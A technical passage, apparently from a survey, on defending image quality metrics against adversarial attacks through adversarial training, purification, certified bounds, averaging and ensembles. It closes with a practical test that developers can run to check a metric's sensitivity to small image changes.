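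The experiments suggest that the choice of training images affects agreement with human ratings more than the choice of labels does. The metric LinearityIQA originally had a rank correlation of 0.931 with human ratings. Training it from scratch on attacked images alone lowered the correlation to 0.837. Starting from a trained metric and mixing in unaltered images raised it to 0.921, and lowering the labels of attacked images by 5% of the scale added only 0.005. Across four no-reference metrics, the final method reduced the correlation by at most 1.8%.

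*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) trains a full-reference metric of the same name without assigning labels to attacked images. Eight of the 16 images in each training batch are left unaltered and serve as anchors. Training penalises the metric if an attacked image does not score between the two anchors that people rated just below and just above its original version.

The table gives rank correlations with human ratings on a standard collection of distorted images. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels, and all of them differed from the attack used in training.

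| Training of BiRQA | Unaltered images | One-step attack | AutoAttack (several strong searches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.350 |
| Adversarial, original labels | 0.902 | 0.571 | 0.357 |
| Adversarial, corrected labels | 0.907 | 0.801 | 0.560 |
| Adversarial, with anchors | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.597 |

Adversarial training with the original labels lowered correlation by 0.052 and brought almost no benefit. Anchors gave the best results under attack and lowered correlation by only 0.013. They also raised LPIPS's correlation under AutoAttack from 0.239 to 0.532, although its correlation on unaltered images fell from 0.893 to 0.860.

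Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova also prove a limit on the error within a batch. If the anchors' scores are accurate to within *a*, every attacked image has an anchor within *b* above and below it, and the remaining ranking loss is at most *c*, then

$$\text{largest error} \le a + b + Rc$$

where *R* is the range of ratings in the batch. In their example, ratings run from 0 to 10, *a* is 0.1, *b* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.01, so no score is off by more than 0.45. This covers the images in the batch and the changes that the training attack found for them. It makes no promise about a new image or a better search.

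Anchors don't fully solve the label problem. Each batch covers a twentieth of the rating scale, so on a scale of 0 to 100 the anchors are about 0.7 points apart. If the noise lowers the true quality of an image by 2 points, its correct score lies below the lower anchor, and training pushes the metric's score back up.

### Penalising the gradient and changing a layer

Since the sum of the absolute gradient entries largely determines how far a small change can move a score, a developer can penalise that sum during training. Computing it exactly would be slow, so Liu and colleagues take a small step *h* in the direction *d* of the fast gradient sign method and measure how much the score *f* changes:

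$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + \lambda\left|\frac{f(x+h\,d)-f(x)}{h}\right|^2$$

The first term is the metric's ordinary training error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no label for the altered image, but only because it assumes the score should stay the same.

On the metric HyperIQA, the typical score change under a one-step attack fell from 19.2 to 7.9 points out of 100. The rank correlation with human ratings of unaltered images fell from 0.899 to 0.859, the largest loss among the four metrics tested. LinearityIQA's correlation fell by only 0.012, but its typical score change fell proportionally much less, from 48.1 to 37.0 points, and the attack still reversed much of its ranking. Increasing λ made scores change less under attack but reduced their agreement with human ratings.

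Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness as Architecture*, change the network itself. They insert a block containing an orthogonal convolution, a filter step that preserves the Euclidean distance between any two inputs and so can't amplify an attack. They then remove 10% of the weights and retrain briefly. Placing the block at the front of LinearityIQA reduced the correlation from 0.926 to 0.766, but placing it near the end reduced it only to 0.923.

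They compared the complete method against a gradient penalty and adversarial training on three metrics. The last two columns show the total score gains from attacks with budgets of 2 to 10 levels, so lower is better.

| Metric | Repair | Rank correlation with people | Gain, one-step attack | Gain, eight-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearityIQA | none | 0.926 | 0.409 | 1.821 |
| LinearityIQA | gradient penalty | 0.904 | 0.305 | 1.479 |
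| LinearityIQA | adversarial training | 0.855 | 0.365 | 1.373 |
| LinearityIQA | new block | 0.921 | 0.261 | 1.481 |
| KonCept | none | 0.915 | 0.359 | 1.190 |
| KonCept | gradient penalty | 0.794 | 0.122 | 0.250 |
| KonCept | adversarial training | 0.815 | 0.062 | 0.078 |
| KonCept | new block | 0.884 | 0.244 | 0.534 |
| TReS | none | 0.918 | 0.300 | 1.086 |
| TReS | gradient penalty | 0.887 | 0.307 | 0.748 |
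| TReS | adversarial training | 0.886 | 0.357 | 1.085 |
| TReS | new block | 0.919 | 0.314 | 1.084 |

Meleshin and colleagues report that their method lowers correlation by less than 1%, but KonCept's correlation fell by 3.4%. The method neither lowered TReS's correlation nor made it more robust. A single length-preserving step doesn't undo amplification by earlier layers, and later layers can amplify the change again. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the gains on KonCept but lowered its correlation by 0.100. It did little for TReS, so the best repair for one metric can fail to help another.

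### Cleaning the image before scoring

Another defence is to leave the metric unchanged and try to remove the attack from the image before scoring it. Most such methods are simple operations like resizing, blurring or JPEG compression. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 defences, mostly of this kind, against 14 attacks on seven no-reference metrics.

They tested most of the cleaning methods against two kinds of attacker. One attacks the metric alone, without knowing about the cleaning. The other, an adaptive attacker, computes gradients through the cleaning step and the metric together. They tested ordinary JPEG compression only against the first kind, so the table shows a differentiable approximation of JPEG instead. The table gives the average distance between the original score and the score after attack and cleaning, as a percentage of the metric's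 range, and rank correlations with human ratings.

| Cleaning method | Correlation, unaltered images | Score shift, unaware attack | Correlation, unaware attack | Score shift, adaptive attack | Correlation, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 60% | 0.453 | – | – |
| Mirror flip | 0.768 | 10% | 0.710 | 88% | 0.356 |
| JPEG imitation with gradients | 0.729 | 12% | 0.703 | 32% | 0.651 |
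| Random noise | 0.707 | 17% | 0.693 | 56% | 0.567 |
| Resizing | 0.688 | 14% | 0.598 | 81% | 0.241 |
| Rotation | 0.667 | 11% | 0.582 | 19% | 0.502 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 18% | 0.347 | 49% | 0.278 |
| DiffPure (diffusion model) | 0.566 | 17% | 0.549 | 28% | 0.466 |

Flipping the image protects a metric well only if the attacker doesn't know about it. The attack is a precise pattern of raised and lowered colour values, and mirroring moves that pattern to the wrong places. An attacker who expects the flip designs the pattern for the mirrored image. Flipping shouldn't make a metric easier to attack than having no defence, so the rise from 60% to 88% probably reflects differences between the two sets of attacks. The results also vary widely between metrics and attacks.

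Chistyakova and colleagues found the same problem with resizing, using the metric KonCept512. They chose the amount of resizing so that the metric agreed with people about as well as it did after adversarial training. Resizing raised the robustness score (higher is better) against a ten-step attack from 0.353 to 0.833, but the score fell to 0.250, below that of the unprotected metric, when the attack accounted for the resizing. The adversarially trained metric, which has no separate cleaning step to get around, scored 0.587. Adding cropping raised that to 0.770 even when the attack accounted for it, so cleaning can still help a metric that is already more robust.

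Cleaning an image should remove the attacker's noise but leave the noise, blur and compression damage that the metric is supposed to measure. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. This can also repair genuine flaws. Even without an attack, DiffPure lowered the metric's correlation with human ratings from 0.748 to 0.566, and it took 2.6 seconds per image.

Methods with random steps held up better against adaptive attacks, but randomness mostly slows an attack. At each step, an attacker can average the gradient over several random draws and follow that. *PurSAMERE* (2026) lists results for attacks using 20 draws per step on a classifier protected by a diffusion-based cleaner. Accuracy fell from 92.5% on unaltered images to an average of 49.1% across three types of attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks on classifiers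 have also defeated image transformations that once looked robust.

### Scores with a proven bound

All the gains above come from tests with particular attacks, and a better search might do more damage. A certified metric comes with a mathematical limit that no search can exceed. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a similarity metric from layers that never increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs. Its embeddings have length 1, and its score is 1 minus their cosine. They proved that

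$$\left|d(x_1+\delta,\,x_2) - d(x_1,\,x_2)\right| \le \lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

The LipSim distance can never change by more than the length of the image change, measured with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone raises 1,000 colour values by one level each, that length is √1000/255, or 0.124, so a LipSim distance of 0.300 must stay between 0.176 and 0.424. Raising all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by one level gives a length of 1.52. Since the distance can only run from 0 to 2, the guarantee then barely limits it. The actual shift from this brightening may be much smaller, but the proof can't rule out a large one.

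The bound also protects rankings. Let *f* be the embedding, and let *x*₀ and *x*₁ be two images that the metric compares with a reference. Their order can't flip as long as the change to the reference is shorter than

$$r = \frac{\left|d(x,x_0)-d(x,x_1)\right|}{\lVert f(x_0)-f(x_1)\rVert_2}$$

If the distances are 0.30 and 0.20 and the two embeddings are 0.5 apart, *r* is 0.2. The embeddings have length 1, so *r* cannot exceed 1. The certificate therefore cannot cover brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by one full level, a change of length 1.52.

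LipSim imitates DreamSim. On a set of comparisons, DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time and LipSim 85.6%. A version of LipSim tuned for stronger guarantees agreed 82.9% of the time. For image changes of length 0.14, 66.4% of that version's answers were both correct and certified, and the share fell to 23.5% at length 0.42. Actual attacks did much less damage than the guarantee allows. A search for damaging changes of length 2.0 reduced DreamSim's agreement to 0.9% but LipSim's only to 72.2%.

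Randomised smoothing also provides a guarantee, and it works with any metric. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, scores them all, and returns the median score or the most common quality class. A small change to the original image hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, which limits how much the result can change.

Gushchin and colleagues included six such methods in their benchmark. One that also removed noise from each copy before scoring had a correlation of 0.78 on unaltered images and 0.76 under attack, although they tested only ten images per attack. Its guarantee covered changes with an average length of 0.19. Brightening every pixel of their 512 by 384 images by one level is a change of length 3.01 (assuming the usual scale from 0 to 1), about 16 times as much. The method gave no answer for 10% of images, and all six methods were slow.

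### Averaging scores and combining metrics

Even without a guarantee, averaging the scores of several slightly altered copies makes a metric steadier. If each copy's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *K* copies has an error of

$$\sigma_K = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

For VQAScore after brightening, σ is estimated at roughly 0.55 points. Averaging over 16 copies reduces the error to 0.14 points if the errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the error is 0.40 points, and adding more copies cannot reduce it below 0.39.

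The kind of alteration matters too. Adding random noise does little against uniform brightening, because all the noisy copies of the brighter image are still brighter. Averaging over brightness offsets from −2 to +2 levels works better. Let *f(k)* be the score of the image at offset *k*. The original then gets the average of *f*(−2) to *f*(2), and the image that is one level brighter gets the average of *f*(−1) to *f*(3). Four of the five terms are the same, so the difference is

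$$\frac{f(3)-f(-2)}{5}$$

If the score jumps irregularly from level to level, this difference is much smaller than a typical jump. If the score rises by 0.4 points with every level, the difference is still 0.4 points. Averaging removes most of the jitter but leaves the bias towards bright pictures, which a generator can exploit during training.

An optimiser can follow the average gradient, as it can with randomised cleaning. E-LPIPS was much harder to attack than LPIPS, but its many random transformations make every score slower to compute. Averaging also helps TIFA and DSG because an answer that changes between "yes" and "no" from copy to copy becomes a fraction, so one uncertain answer no longer has to move the score by a full step.

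Combining different metrics can remove errors that averaging one metric can't, as long as the metrics don't share those errors. It offers less protection against a search, which can target the most sensitive part of the combination. DreamSim joins the embeddings of three networks. In tests by Ghazanfari and colleagues, an attack of length 0.5 lowered its agreement with people to 46.3%. When the three networks were tested on their own, agreement was 81.9% for DINO, 72.3% for OpenCLIP and 29.9% for CLIP. At length 2.0, DreamSim did worse than each of the three.

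Taking the lowest score instead of the mean prevents an attacker from raising the result by inflating a single metric's score. If three metrics each give an image 60 points and an attack raises one of them to 90, the mean rises to 70 but the minimum stays at 60. The minimum makes sabotage easier, though, because an attack that lowers any one score lowers the result. Neither rule helps when one change raises all the scores, as vivid colours can when several metrics build on CLIP.

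### A test developers can run

Before relying on a metric, a developer can measure how much harmless changes affect it on the images that matter. The test needs at least two models to compare, several hundred prompts, and fixed settings for everything else, including the questions in a question-based metric. The developer scores each image once as a baseline and then again in the following versions:

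| Version | How to make it | Likely cause if the score changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same file | no change, but in a different batch | randomness or rounding in the software |
| One-level change | add 1 to every value below 255, and separately subtract 1 from every value above 0; save without loss | a response to brightness, or rounding inside the network |
| One-pixel shift | crop the original and the shifted version to the same size, without a blank edge; score both crops | aliasing or the patch grid |
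| Re-encoding | save as a high-quality JPEG and open it again | a response to fine detail or compression |

For every version, the report should give the signed mean of each model's score changes, their standard deviation and the largest single change, along with the gap between the models. For two models A and B, the new gap is the old gap plus A's signed mean change minus B's.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 images per model, in which model A leads by 0.80 points.

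| Version | Signed mean, A | Signed mean, B | Standard deviation | Largest change | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same file | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| One level brighter | −0.35 | +0.25 | 0.90 | 8.1 | 0.20 |
| One-pixel shift | −0.04 | −0.05 | 1.10 | 9.4 | 0.81 |
| JPEG | −0.60 | −0.55 | 1.20 | 10.2 | 0.75 |

Scoring the same file twice changes almost nothing, so the software is stable here. The shift moves single scores by more than a point on average, but the changes go in both directions and cancel out, so the gap between the models remains. Brightening is a problem for this comparison because it affects the two models differently. With a standard deviation of 0.90, chance alone would typically move a mean over 1,000 images by only about 0.03 points. JPEG compression is harmless if it is applied to both models' images, but applying it only to model A's images shrinks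 that model's lead from 0.80 to 0.20.

The standard deviation and the largest change matter more than the means for choosing between individual images. A developer who picks the best of several candidates should compare these two values with the score differences among candidates for the same prompt.

Passing this test doesn't show that a metric can withstand optimisation. If the metric will serve as a reward, the developer should also run a gradient search with a budget of one or two levels. The search must include any cleaning or averaging that the finished system uses. A metric that fails may still be usable for a short training run, but a rising score is poor evidence of progress.

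At least one other metric should therefore stay out of the optimisation loop. It should use a different kind of network, since a second metric built on CLIP may share the first one's errors. Even if this metric is kept out of the reward, using it to decide when to stop training or which version to keep starts to favour versions that it wrongly scores highly.

At regular intervals, people should compare a sample of images from before and after training without knowing which is which. With 200 independent comparisons, a preference rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a clear preference for the older images while the reward is still rising, but not to confirm a small improvement.
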